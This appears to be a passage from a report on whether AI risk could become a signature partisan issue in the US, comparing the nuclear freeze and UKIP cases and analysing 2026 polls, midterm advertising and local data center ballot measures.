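The freeze campaign is the closest of these cases to AI risk, because experts began it to prevent a catastrophe that had not yet happened. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, urged American peace groups to unite behind a single demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes the plan that Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa drew up for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would recruit peace organizations, then major interest groups, then the general public, and enter electoral politics last.

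Supporters put the nuclear freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, earlier than planned. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. Many people then joined the campaign because the new administration was building more weapons and talking openly about winning a nuclear war. In June 1982, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York.

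That fall ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted on freeze measures. According to Wittner, the votes covered about a third of the electorate, and the freeze won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. Southern Changes' *The Freeze Down South* (1983) reports more than eleven million votes in favor. The freeze won 66 to 34 in New Jersey, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, but only 52 to 48 in California. Support averaged 72 percent across five polls in 1983.

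Some of this support was shallow. Maar cites a *Newsweek* poll from March 1982 in which 60 percent favored a freeze while 43 percent had not heard of the campaign for one. The referendums also required little of anyone, since a state can't negotiate with a foreign power and voters gave up nothing by voting yes.

The White House took the freeze campaign seriously as a threat to Reagan's reelection. Maar found a memo from April 1982 in which an aide, Red Cavaney, advised against attacking people who supported the freeze, because their beliefs might have moral roots. The administration would agree that nuclear war was terrible and argue that military strength was the way to prevent it. Another memo recommended stressing Reagan's opposition to abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, who had endorsed a freeze. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield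 against missiles. Its supporters had been promoting it as an answer to the freeze, and Maar thinks it took away much of the campaign's momentum.

Democrats in Congress were less committed than they sounded. The nuclear freeze resolution that the House passed in May 1983 was nonbinding and left the American and Soviet governments to decide "when and how" to stop. The following week Congress authorized money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Republican Senate rejected the resolution that November.

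The Democrats added the nuclear freeze to their platform in 1984. Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign Prevented an Apocalypse, So Can the Climate Movement* (2015) reports that the freeze campaign's electoral arm, Freeze Voter, had 20,000 volunteers in 32 states that year. Walter Mondale, the presidential nominee, promised a freeze, and a campaign brochure reproduced in Democracy in Action's *1984 Democratic Presidential Primary* listed it first among his plans for nuclear weapons. But in *Arms Control and the 1984 Election*, Mondale set out a five-step program that gave the freeze only one sentence. The first step endorsed the Trident submarine, the Stealth bomber and cruise missiles. Maar concludes that Mondale, who lost 49 states to Reagan, never made arms control a defining issue.

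The freeze passed the first of the five tests for a signature issue but made little progress on the others. News coverage fell sharply after 1983, and the campaign merged with another peace group in 1987. Wittner still considers the freeze a success, because it pressured Reagan to negotiate and because Mikhail Gorbachev listened to the wider disarmament movement. Other historians credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. If Wittner is right, a movement can change policy through a president who opposes it, even when the party that adopted its demand loses badly.

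The White House Accord of September 2026 is a possible counterpart to Reagan's response. It lets the Trump administration say that it takes AI risk seriously while leaving the companies to regulate themselves.

### UKIP and the referendum pledge

The historian Alan Sked founded the UK Independence Party in 1993 to take Britain out of the European Union. The party won no seat in the House of Commons for two decades, because each district elects only the candidate with the most votes. Small parties had a better chance in elections to the European Parliament, where Britain allotted its seats by share of the vote from 1999. UKIP came third in those elections in 2004 and second in 2009.

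David Cameron, the Conservative leader from 2005, at first dismissed UKIP, calling its members "fruitcakes" in 2006. In October 2011, 81 Conservative members of Parliament defied him by voting for a referendum on EU membership. On January 23, 2013, Cameron gave way and promised to hold a referendum by the end of 2017 if the Conservatives won the next election.

Europe ranked far below the economy in polls about the country's main problems, and many people who turned to UKIP were at least as worried about immigration, which EU rules on free movement made hard to limit. UKIP gained support by linking EU membership, a constitutional question that few people followed, to immigration, which many already complained about. A party could similarly link AI risk to the AI backlash, although its voters might then care only about the backlash.

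Cameron's pledge didn't quickly shrink UKIP. UKIP won the 2014 European election in Britain with about 27 percent of the vote, and two Conservative members of Parliament defected to it later that year. In the 2015 general election it took nearly 13 percent of the vote but only one seat, while the Conservatives won a majority. The pledge may have kept some Conservatives from leaving, but nobody knows how UKIP would have done without it.

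Britain voted 52 to 48 percent to leave in the June 2016 referendum, and Cameron, who had campaigned to stay, resigned. UKIP fell below 2 percent in the 2017 election. But two years later, with Britain still in the EU, the new Brexit Party won the European election and the Conservatives came fifth. The Conservatives finally gained from the issue in December 2019, when Boris Johnson won a large majority on a promise to complete the exit. That was nearly seven years after the referendum pledge, and the issue had by then brought down two Conservative prime ministers, so the strategy does not look successful for the people who chose it.

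### What carries over to AI risk

Parties moved furthest on an issue when a group could punish them for not acting. Pro-life groups could defeat a Republican in a primary, environmental groups could withhold endorsements, and UKIP could take votes from the Conservatives. Supporters of a nuclear freeze were very numerous but had less leverage. Some activists backed Jesse Jackson in the 1984 Democratic primaries, but once Mondale was the nominee, a voter who wanted a freeze was unlikely to vote for Reagan. People worried about AI risk will be in a similar position in 2028 unless they can affect who wins the nomination.

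AI risk also differs from the earlier issues in ways that affect how easily a party can adopt it.

| Issue | Who raised it | The harm | Organized money against action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Activists on both sides | A moral dispute that new evidence rarely settles | No large industry |
| Environment | Scientists, then mass-membership groups | Visible smog and polluted rivers | Energy and farm businesses, increasingly Republican |
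| Nuclear freeze | Arms control researchers | Known from 1945, though nobody could say how likely a war was | Defense contractors, with ties to both parties |
| EU membership | A small party and Conservative rebels | Disputed, but linked to everyday complaints | Most large businesses favored staying |
| AI risk | AI researchers, company staff and executives | A catastrophe whose likelihood experts dispute | AI companies and investors, with money in both parties |

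Forsberg showed that an issue raised by experts can gain a mass following, but she had reduced a technical subject to one demand that fit on a ballot. The proposals for AI risk so far involve audits, embedded evaluators and incident reports, which are much harder to put to voters as a yes-or-no question. People also knew what a nuclear weapon did to a city, whereas the worst public evidence about AI agents in 2026 was that they had broken into computer systems. Voters have to accept a further argument to believe that such agents could cause a catastrophe.

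Industry money may be the bigger obstacle. Democrats could oppose oil companies without losing many of their own donors. Defense contractors are a closer comparison to AI companies, since Karol found that they gave 53 percent of their contributions to Democrats in 1990, when Democrats controlled Congress. The figures begin too late to show what contractors did during the freeze campaign, but a party that depends on an industry's money has a reason to pass resolutions supporting a freeze while continuing to fund the missiles.

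The timing also counts against a signature issue by 2028. The freeze reached the Democratic platform about four years after Forsberg's written proposal and two years after the largest referendums, so a platform plank on AI risk in the summer of 2028 is quite feasible. But voters took around a decade to sort themselves by party on abortion, and longer on the environment. The fifth test requires less than that, because people can learn which party talks about an issue before they change their loyalties, but two years is still very short.

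These four cases probably make adoption look more likely than it is, because each became famous when at least one major party took it up. Carmines and Stimson thought most issues are resolved or fade without changing the parties, and historians have little reason to write about those. Karol gives Prohibition as an example of an issue that lasted for years without clearly dividing the parties. Republicans were more favorable to it on average, but both parties contained many supporters and opponents until its repeal in 1933. A fair estimate of the odds would start with every cause that had an active movement in, say, 1970 and count how many had been adopted by a party ten years later. None of the studies of these four cases attempts that count.

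Researchers can also go wrong by looking too early. Several who studied the 1980 election concluded that abortion had no effect on how people voted. Adams showed that the parties were still switching sides on the issue, so pro-life voters no longer clearly favored the Democrats but did not yet favor the Republicans.

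## Which party voters trust on AI

Pollsters asked Americans at least eight times in 2026 which party they preferred on AI. The results ranged from a 2-point Republican lead to a 13-point Democratic lead, and in several polls the largest group chose neither party. The questions were all about AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence on the fifth test, which concerns catastrophic harm.

### The polls of 2026

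In the first half of the year, neither party had a clear advantage. In an NBC News poll from early March, 20 percent of registered voters thought Republicans were better on AI and 19 percent thought Democrats were (Washington Times, 2026). A third considered both parties inadequate, and another 24 percent saw little difference between them. In April, a Fox News poll found Democrats ahead by 51 to 46 percent, within the margin of error. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026) had the parties tied at 17 percent in June.

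In July, Pew Research Center asked US adults which party they agreed with in twelve policy areas. On AI, 51 percent said they agreed with neither (*Republican Party advantage on immigration narrows*, 2026).

Four more poll results came out in September and October, around the time of Amodei's September 12 call for a slowdown. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll, released on September 15, that put Republicans ahead by 42 to 40 percent. Within a week, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters, but only subscribers can see the figures for each party. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) then put Democrats ahead by 42 to 29 percent, and Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but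 Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) put them ahead by 32 to 23 percent.

The last column of the table leaves out everyone who named no party and shows what share of the rest chose Democrats.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Named no party | Democratic share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, via The Washington Times | Feb. 27–March 3 | 1,000 registered voters | 19% | 20% | 61% | 49% |
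| Fox News | April 17–20 | 1,001 registered voters | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| YouGov | June 3–7 | 1,086 adult citizens | 17% | 17% | 66% | 50% |
| Times/Siena, via Rothschild | Released Sept. 15 | Voters | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released Sept. 29 | Registered voters | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| Navigator Research | Oct. 1–5 | Americans | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

### Why the results differ

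Much of the variation between polls comes from how easily respondents could avoid choosing a party. Fox seems to have pressed for an answer, since only 3 percent of its respondents didn't choose either party. YouGov offered "both about the same" and "not sure", and two thirds of its respondents picked one of those options.

When forced to choose, people with no opinion on AI will mostly name the party they already support. In the Fox News poll, 84 percent of Republicans chose Republicans. In YouGov's version of the question, put to 1,081 adult citizens in December 2025 (*Party Handling of Issues*, 2025), only 44 percent of Republicans and 41 percent of Democrats chose their own party. On the economy, more than three quarters of each group did. A forced choice can therefore make voters appear to have a view of the parties on AI when many don't.

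Among people who named a party, Democrats got between 49 and 53 percent in the polls from March to mid-September, and 58 and 59 percent in the two later polls. Quinnipiac's 13-point lead and Navigator's 9-point lead therefore reflect nearly the same split among those who chose, and they differ mostly because of how many people declined to choose.

The timing suggests that the September warnings helped Democrats. The Times/Siena poll came out three days after Amodei's essay, so many respondents probably hadn't heard about the essay when they were interviewed. Rasmussen began interviewing on September 16. Trump had meanwhile been attacking people who worried about AI, which may have made the parties easier to tell apart.

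Times/Siena and Quinnipiac differed by 15 points on AI, which is probably too much for sampling error. A more Democratic sample doesn't explain the gap, because the Democratic lead on the economy, the cost of living and immigration averaged just over 7 points in both polls. Opinion on AI likely shifted between the two polls, but they come from different pollsters, so the wording or order of the questions could also explain the difference.

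Age divides voters on this question, so a poll's result also depends on who answers. Rothschild reports that in the Times/Siena poll, Democrats led on AI by 32 points among people aged 18 to 29 and trailed by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. Men favored Republicans by 14 points, and women favored Democrats by 6. A sample of likely voters usually contains fewer young people than a sample of all adults, which should help Republicans, but Rasmussen's sample of likely voters still favored Democrats.

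Navigator's result needs some caution because Navigator is a progressive polling project and its question compared Democrats with "Trump and Republicans", which brings in an unpopular president. But neither seems to have made much difference, since the Democratic share was no higher than in Quinnipiac's poll.

### How much of the lead is about AI

A party that is ahead on everything will be ahead on AI too. To see whether voters trust it on AI in particular, one can subtract its average lead on the other issues in the same poll:

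**AI-specific lead = lead on AI − average lead on the other issues**

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about six other issues. Democrats led by 24 points on health care, 13 on the cost of living, 12 on corruption, 8 on international conflicts, 6 on the economy and 3 on immigration, an average of 11. Their lead on AI was 13, only 2 points above that average. Leaving out health care, or counting only people who chose a party, raises the difference to about 5 points. Either way, most of their lead on AI reflects a general advantage across issues rather than anything they did about AI.

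The same subtraction gives a very different result for the Times/Siena poll. Democrats led by an average of 8 points on four other issues (7 on the economy, 8 on the cost of living, 7 on immigration and 10 on the deficit) but trailed by 2 on AI, so their AI-specific lead was minus 10. AI was the only issue in that poll where Republicans led.

The two polls suggest that in September Democrats went from doing much worse on AI than on other issues to doing about as well. A party that wants AI as a signature issue needs to do better on it than on other issues.

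YouGov's series gives a longer view because it repeats the same question. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2025) found the parties tied on AI at 18 percent each in July 2025. Republicans led by 22 to 15 in September 2025 and by 20 to 18 that December, and the parties were tied again in June 2026. Between September 2025 and June 2026, Democrats gained 7 points relative to Republicans on AI, compared with 11 on the economy and 12 on immigration. Their improvement on AI looks like part of a general recovery, though it was slightly weaker than on the other two issues.

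The share who saw no difference between the parties or weren't sure rose only from 64 percent in July 2025 to 66 percent in June 2026, after a year of near-constant news about AI. In December 2025, that share was higher for AI than for any of the other 26 issues on the list, including Venezuela and redistricting.

Other pollsters found the same thing. In October, 44 percent told Navigator Research that they trusted neither party on AI or didn't know, compared with 20 percent on immigration and 26 percent on jobs and the economy. In Pew Research Center's July survey, 51 percent agreed with neither party on AI, while roughly 27 percent didn't side with either on economic policy. Some of these people have no opinion and others dislike both parties' approach. A party could probably win over people with no opinion more easily, but most of the polls don't separate the two groups. NBC's poll does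 to some extent, and the largest group in it, a third of voters, thought both parties were inadequate.

### Since the midterms

The Democratic landslide may have changed these numbers, but no pollster appears to have published results since November 3 on which party voters trust more on AI. YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 citizens on November 20–23 which party would better handle foreign policy, the economy, crime, and taxes and spending, but did not ask about AI. This suggests that AI is far from being an issue on which pollsters routinely compare the parties.

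The available evidence is about Trump. According to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos survey in November found that 56 percent of registered voters disapproved of his record on AI and 26 percent approved. Ipsos (2026) put his approval among registered voters at 36 percent overall and 29 percent on the economy in the week after the election. AI is therefore one of his weaker subjects by approval. Fewer voters disapproved of his record on AI than on the economy, where disapproval was 67 percent, because more had no opinion on AI.

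His rating was falling before the vote. In September, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that 57 percent of 1,000 respondents thought he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March, while 23 percent thought he had handled it well.

Many voters unhappy with Trump on AI don't yet trust Democrats on it either. In the October survey by Navigator Research, 52 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and only 32 percent trusted Democrats on it, so at least one person in five disapproved of Trump and didn't trust Democrats. Democrats may still have benefited on the issue just by being out of power.

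### The gap between partisans

Democrats and Republicans differ more clearly about AI itself than about which party should handle it. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in mid-September, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. In the April Fox News poll, 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavorable opinion of AI, while 53 percent of Republicans had a favorable one. Independents were the most negative, at 64 percent unfavorable.

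The divide extends to the AI backlash. In a survey in February and March, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 37 percent of Democrats were very or somewhat worried about losing work to AI, against 21 percent of Republicans. Democrats opposed new data centers in their area by 57 to 17 percent, and Republicans by 38 to 28. Republican opposition may have grown since then. In the September survey by UMass Poll, Republicans were opposed by 52 to 18 percent, and even Trump's strongest supporters were opposed by 42 to 25. The two surveys used different wording and samples, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

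The clearest evidence that Republicans and Democrats are diverging is in how they rate companies. In May, Axios reported on the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in America. In 2024 OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the difference was 12 points. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Partisans seem to be reacting to particular companies and their ties to Trump at least as much as to the technology.

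The trend in opinions of AI itself is less clear. Axios reported that 44 percent of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, as had 35 percent of Democrats. Republicans' opinion of AI was about as favorable in Navigator Research's October survey (54 to 39 percent) as it had been in December 2025 (55 to 38), despite a sharp dip in September. There is clearly a partisan gap in worry about AI's risks, but finding out whether it is growing would require asking the same question over time and breaking down the answers by party.

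Republicans and Democrats still agree on a good deal about AI. YouGov (2026) found in February that Republicans trusted AI more than Democrats did, but that only a minority in each party trusted it. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans held that view in an October AP-NORC poll, which is too many to come from one party's supporters. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Respondents can say this without giving anything up, and their answers don't show what they mean by safety. Still, this agreement between the parties is what one would expect of a valence issue.

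This is a fairly good starting position for Democrats. Their voters are the most worried, so taking up AI risk would be unlikely to split them, and many independents share the concern. This pattern of concern also resembles the early sorting of opinion that O'Brian found on abortion.

### Trust on AI risk in particular

None of these polls measures which party voters trust to prevent a catastrophe. A person who wants lower electricity bills, a parent worried about chatbots and someone who fears losing control of AI can all tell a pollster that Democrats would handle AI better. Even people answering the YouGov question about very serious risks could have been thinking of job losses or fake videos.

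The polls also measure competence or agreement, not which party voters think cares most about AI or which one comes to mind first. Competence ratings closely followed party liking in the Belgian study, so a Democratic lead on "handling" AI in a year when voters were angry with Republicans is weak evidence that people connect Democrats with the issue.

A better question would name the danger, for example by asking which party cares more about preventing advanced AI from escaping human control or helping terrorists build weapons. It would also let people answer "neither", and the pollster would ask the same thing about several other issues for comparison.

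The party voters trust on AI risk might not match the polls on AI in general. Voters who think of AI risk as a problem of corporate regulation would probably lean toward Democrats, who led on corruption by 5 points in YouGov's June survey. Those who think of it as a security threat might lean toward Republicans, who led on the military by 9 points in the same survey.

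## How much AI weighs in votes, and which worries carry the weight

Being trusted on an issue helps a party only with people who choose a candidate because of that issue. Political scientists call an issue's importance to voters its salience, and the minority who care enough about an issue to vote on it an issue public. In surveys from the fall of 2026, the share of American voters influenced by AI as an issue ranged from under 0.5% to over 50%.

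### One issue or several

The lowest figure comes from an October New York Times/Siena poll that let people name the issue that mattered most in deciding their vote. Under 0.5 percent named AI or data centers, which tied for 19th place, and the economy came first with 22 percent (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). The highest figure comes from the NBC exit poll, in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, *The AI Factions*, 2026).

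| Poll | What voters had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Times/Siena, October | Name the issue that matters most to their vote | Under 0.5% said AI or data centers |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Pick the country's most important problem | 3% said AI |
| NBC News, October | Give the country's most important issue | 3% said AI data centers |
| NBC exit poll, November | Rate how much AI and data centers mattered to their vote | 56% said crucial or major |

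A voter can have only one most important issue but can call any number of things a major factor. Someone who voted mainly on grocery prices but also disliked a planned data center would count in the exit poll but not in the other three. The exit pollsters also raised the subject themselves, while people in the Times/Siena poll had to think of it on their own.

An issue can be a major factor for voters without changing how they vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. The networks have long pooled their exit polls, so this is probably the same survey and shouldn't count as separate evidence. Most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

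Questions that allow only one answer have the opposite fault, because they can miss a worry when respondents name a broader one instead. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that voters' main objection to data centers is higher electricity prices, and that the cost of living was the top concern in NBC's October poll. A person angry about a power bill would probably have answered "cost of living", while someone afraid of losing control of AI has less reason to choose another answer. The low figures therefore probably understate the backlash against data centers more than concern about AI risk. Since some of the 3 percent who named AI must have been thinking of jobs or chatbots, the issue public for AI risk is likely smaller than 3 percent.

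Hashim and colleagues still found the numbers remarkable for an issue that affected almost nobody's vote in 2024. AI ranked above crime, guns and racism in a Times/Siena poll of battleground states, and above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The battleground ranking is shaky, though, because less than 1 percent of respondents chose AI, which would be fewer than ten people in a poll of 1,000.

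Industry groups replied that AI had moved few votes and that safety groups were taking credit for victories that had other causes. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group, noted that AI and data centers rated lowest of the five issues in the exit poll. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes this argument and rejects it. Merchant thinks voters see data centers, inequality and billionaires' campaign spending as connected, and considers the disputed 23 percent (probably the share who said "crucial") high.

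Kovacevich's comparison is accurate but a little unfair, since pollsters have room only for issues they expect to matter, and an issue ranked fifth of five may still rank well above most others. But the industry seems to be right about votes changed by AI alone. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) argued in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not appear to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy.

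### What AI could add to a party's margin

These figures can go into the formula for a party's gain in votes. The share of voters who base their vote on AI is the hardest part to measure. The 3 percent who call AI the country's top problem are a reasonable stand-in, although some of them will have based their vote on another issue.

Democrats led by 13 points on AI in Quinnipiac's September poll. The same lead among the 3 percent would add 0.39 points to their margin over Republicans. If the 3 percent split 80 to 20 for Democrats, a 60-point lead, the gain would be 1.8 points. The table also includes a 2-point lead, the Democrats' AI-specific lead in the same poll.

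| Share who decide on AI | 2-point lead | 13-point lead | 60-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| 3% | 0.06 | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| 23% | 0.46 | 3.0 | 13.8 |

The results are in percentage points of margin, before subtracting any losses. The bottom row shows why the exit poll can't be used to estimate the share of voters who decided on AI. If 23 percent had really done so and split 80 to 20, the issue would have moved the national margin by almost 14 points, which nobody on either side of the argument believes.

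Even 1.8 points overstates the gain, because many of these voters would have backed Democrats anyway. If they would have split 60 to 40 for Democrats without AI, Democrats would already have led among them by 20 points. AI would then account for only 40 points of the 60-point lead, and the gain would fall to 1.2 points.

A gain of that size can still matter in a close election. In 2024 Trump carried Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by roughly 0.9 to 1.7 points, and winning all three would have given Kamala Harris the presidency. A uniform shift of 1.8 points toward her would have changed the winner, but a shift of 0.39 points would not have flipped any state. How much a party gains depends on whether AI voters lean slightly its way or almost all support it.

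### Carson's argument about intense voters

Brad Carson leads Public First, a network of super PACs that supports AI safety. He describes politics as "stitching together intense voters", even when there are few of them. Hashim and colleagues agree. They note that gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, but both have single-issue followings large enough to swing elections.

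The arithmetic supports Carson on size, since three percent of voters is enough if nearly all of them vote the same way and would not have done so otherwise. AI risk doesn't yet meet either condition. Voters who care about abortion can usually tell from the party label which candidate agrees with them, but the label was much less help on AI safety in 2026. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found the parties' averages close together on safety, regulation, national security and jobs. They were far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters who see little difference between the candidates are unlikely to split 80 to 20.

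The second condition is a problem because the people most worried about AI already lean Democratic, and the Democratic Party gains less from turning out a supporter than from converting a Republican. A worried Democrat who votes instead of staying home adds one vote to the party's margin, while a Republican who switches sides adds two.

Carson's argument works better for primaries, where far fewer people vote. If one in ten general-election voters took part in a party's primary, and a third of the 3 percent were among them, they would make up 10 percent of that primary's electorate, enough to decide a crowded contest. Voters who feel strongly also give money and volunteer, which the formula leaves out. But none of this helps make AI risk in particular a signature issue unless these voters feel strongly because of the danger of catastrophe.

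### Electricity bills and corruption in the ads

Campaigns spent heavily on ads that brought up AI or data centers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime, according to a Washington Post analysis that Hashim and colleagues cite. By early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centers, according to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a later AdImpact total of $311 million for ads mentioning AI data centers in 137 races, including $234 million from Democrats and $71 million from Republicans. Ad spending on most subjects jumps in the last two months of a campaign, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that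 strategists had become more confident in the message. These totals also include the full cost of ads that mention data centers in only one line.

Most of the ads linked AI to prices or corruption. *The AI Election* (2026), an analysis by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, found messages about "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress and governor. Democratic campaigns used them more than four times as often as Republican ones (125 to 28). The most common themes were that data centers raised the cost of living and that Republicans had traded favors with rich technology executives. In Alaska, for example, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed data centers for rising bills. Annie Andrews, who unseated Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, ran ads that called the senator "Data Center Darline" and accused her of putting Trump's data center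 ahead of residents' living expenses, according to Newsweek.

The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the House, took the same approach. It may not coordinate privately with super PACs, so it posts suggested messages on its public website for them to copy, a practice called redboxing. Hashim and colleagues report that the guidance for almost half of the key battleground races mentioned AI and data centers. The guidance focused on Republicans who had voted for what the committee called $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers. This line of attack targets giveaways to big business and would work about as well against any other unpopular industry.

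At least one ad that aired was about catastrophic risk. It ran in Montana and featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a striking exception and don't report any effect on the race. Tech Oversight also found some candidates warning about AI's dangers, but it lists these warnings among the new and inventive messages, not the common ones. Its search terms included "data center", "big tech" and "kids online" but nothing about extinction or loss of control, so its count can't be used to tell how many such ads there were. There is no sign that they made up close to one in ten of the party's ads, the threshold in the third of the five tests.

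Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and called AI the most important issue of the election. But even he explicitly tied the issue to jobs and affordability, according to *Three midterm tests of AI's political influence* (Curi, 2026).

### What people voted against locally

Data centers were also directly on the ballot in November, and the industry lost 40 of the 41 local measures, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Reason counted two industry wins instead of one.

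*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 measures in Ohio, more than half of the total, and seven in Illinois. Each of these two states already has over 200 data centers. Voters in four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and voters in five others, including Urbana and Piqua, approved outright bans. People tend to organize a local vote where a project is already unpopular, so these places are not a random sample of the country. But opposition is broad enough that the industry would probably have lost in most other places too. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

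Few of these voters seem to have been thinking about the dangers of AI itself. In September, UMass Poll asked people to explain in their own words how they felt about local data centers and used AI to sort the answers. Environmental damage and the use of natural resources came up in 28 percent of the answers, land use and local disruption in 15 percent, general distrust of AI and the industry in 13 percent, and utility bills in 10 percent. Jesse Rhodes, a co-director of the poll, concluded that opposition to data centers should not be taken as a sign of wider fears about AI.

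Others do see the backlash against data centers as a stand-in, but for anger about money and power. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers a convenient proxy for larger debates, and links the backlash to income inequality, low taxes on technology firms and billionaires' closeness to political leaders. Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, says data centers became a proxy for frustration over utility bills. NJTODAY.NEWS reports that in the group's post-election survey, conducted by Hart Research, voters in battleground districts blamed AI data centers more than anything else for making energy prices worse.

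Utility bills look like a minor concern in the UMass data but a central one in Climate Power's. This may be because people explaining why they don't want a data center nearby think first of water, noise and farmland, while people asked about energy prices look for something to blame. Climate Power also wants data centers to run on clean energy, so it has a reason to emphasize their effect on bills. Few voters in either survey brought up catastrophe.

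In the Hart survey, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers by election day, though Climate Power said neither party had led on the issue in August. That is wider than their lead on AI in general in any of the fall polls. The comparison is rough because the voters and the wording differ, but it fits with campaign spending. Democrats spent three times as much as Republicans on ads about data centers. They spent very little on AI risk, so the election offers hardly any evidence about what they could gain from it.

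### Whether the messages worked

Election results can't show which messages worked, because campaigns don't choose their messages at random. Reason noted that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested that Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, so voters saw little difference between the candidates on the issue. A simpler explanation is that candidates in close races buy more ads on everything. Tech Oversight found the themes it tracked in 86 percent of the Senate races rated as toss-ups and in every toss-up race for governor, and candidates in toss-ups seldom win by much.

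Newsweek's count of defeated incumbents has a similar weakness. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election, 13 were boosters on its scale. But the average House Republican probably leaned that way too, and many of the losers held swing seats that were vulnerable for other reasons.

A randomized message test avoids these problems. Researchers would show similar groups of voters different ads, one about AI causing a catastrophe and others about jobs, electricity bills, children's safety or corruption, while a control group watched something unrelated. Any difference in how the groups then planned to vote would be due to the ads. The effects are usually small, so researchers would need roughly 10,000 people per ad to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two ads. They would need fewer if they also asked people how they planned to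 vote before showing the ads.

Campaigns routinely run tests like this and usually keep the results private. Tech Oversight argues that more than 130 campaigns would not have paid for ads on tech accountability without conclusive testing first, but it doesn't describe the tests' designs or report their effects. Its argument also combines several messages. If the private tests were as favorable as it believes, they mainly favored messages about prices and corruption, because the campaigns broadcast those. According to Reason, strategists in both parties told the New York Post shortly before the election that attacks on data centers were performing poorly with voters, but they didn't publish their numbers either.

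Some campaign polling has become public. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favors AI regulation, paid Workbench Strategy to survey four swing House districts. Curi (2026) reports in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* that voters there were more concerned about efforts to block state AI laws than about data centers, and that they trusted Democrats over Republicans by 7 to 10 points to hold AI executives accountable. The group then bought $4 million in ads attacking four Republican incumbents for voting in 2025 to block state AI laws.

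This is more encouraging for AI risk as an issue than the data center results, since the blocked laws could have included rules on catastrophic harm. But the message is also about powerful companies escaping the law, which a parent worried about chatbots could support just as easily. Majorities in all four districts said candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote, but that question has the same weakness as the one in the exit poll. Tomorrow Together also had an interest in the result and released the findings to promote its ads.

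Polls showing large majorities for AI safety are no substitute for testing whether a campaign message about it changes votes. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April chose stricter AI rules over keeping America's lead over China. Unlike most polls on AI safety, this one included a tradeoff, but respondents did not have to give up a candidate they preferred for other reasons.

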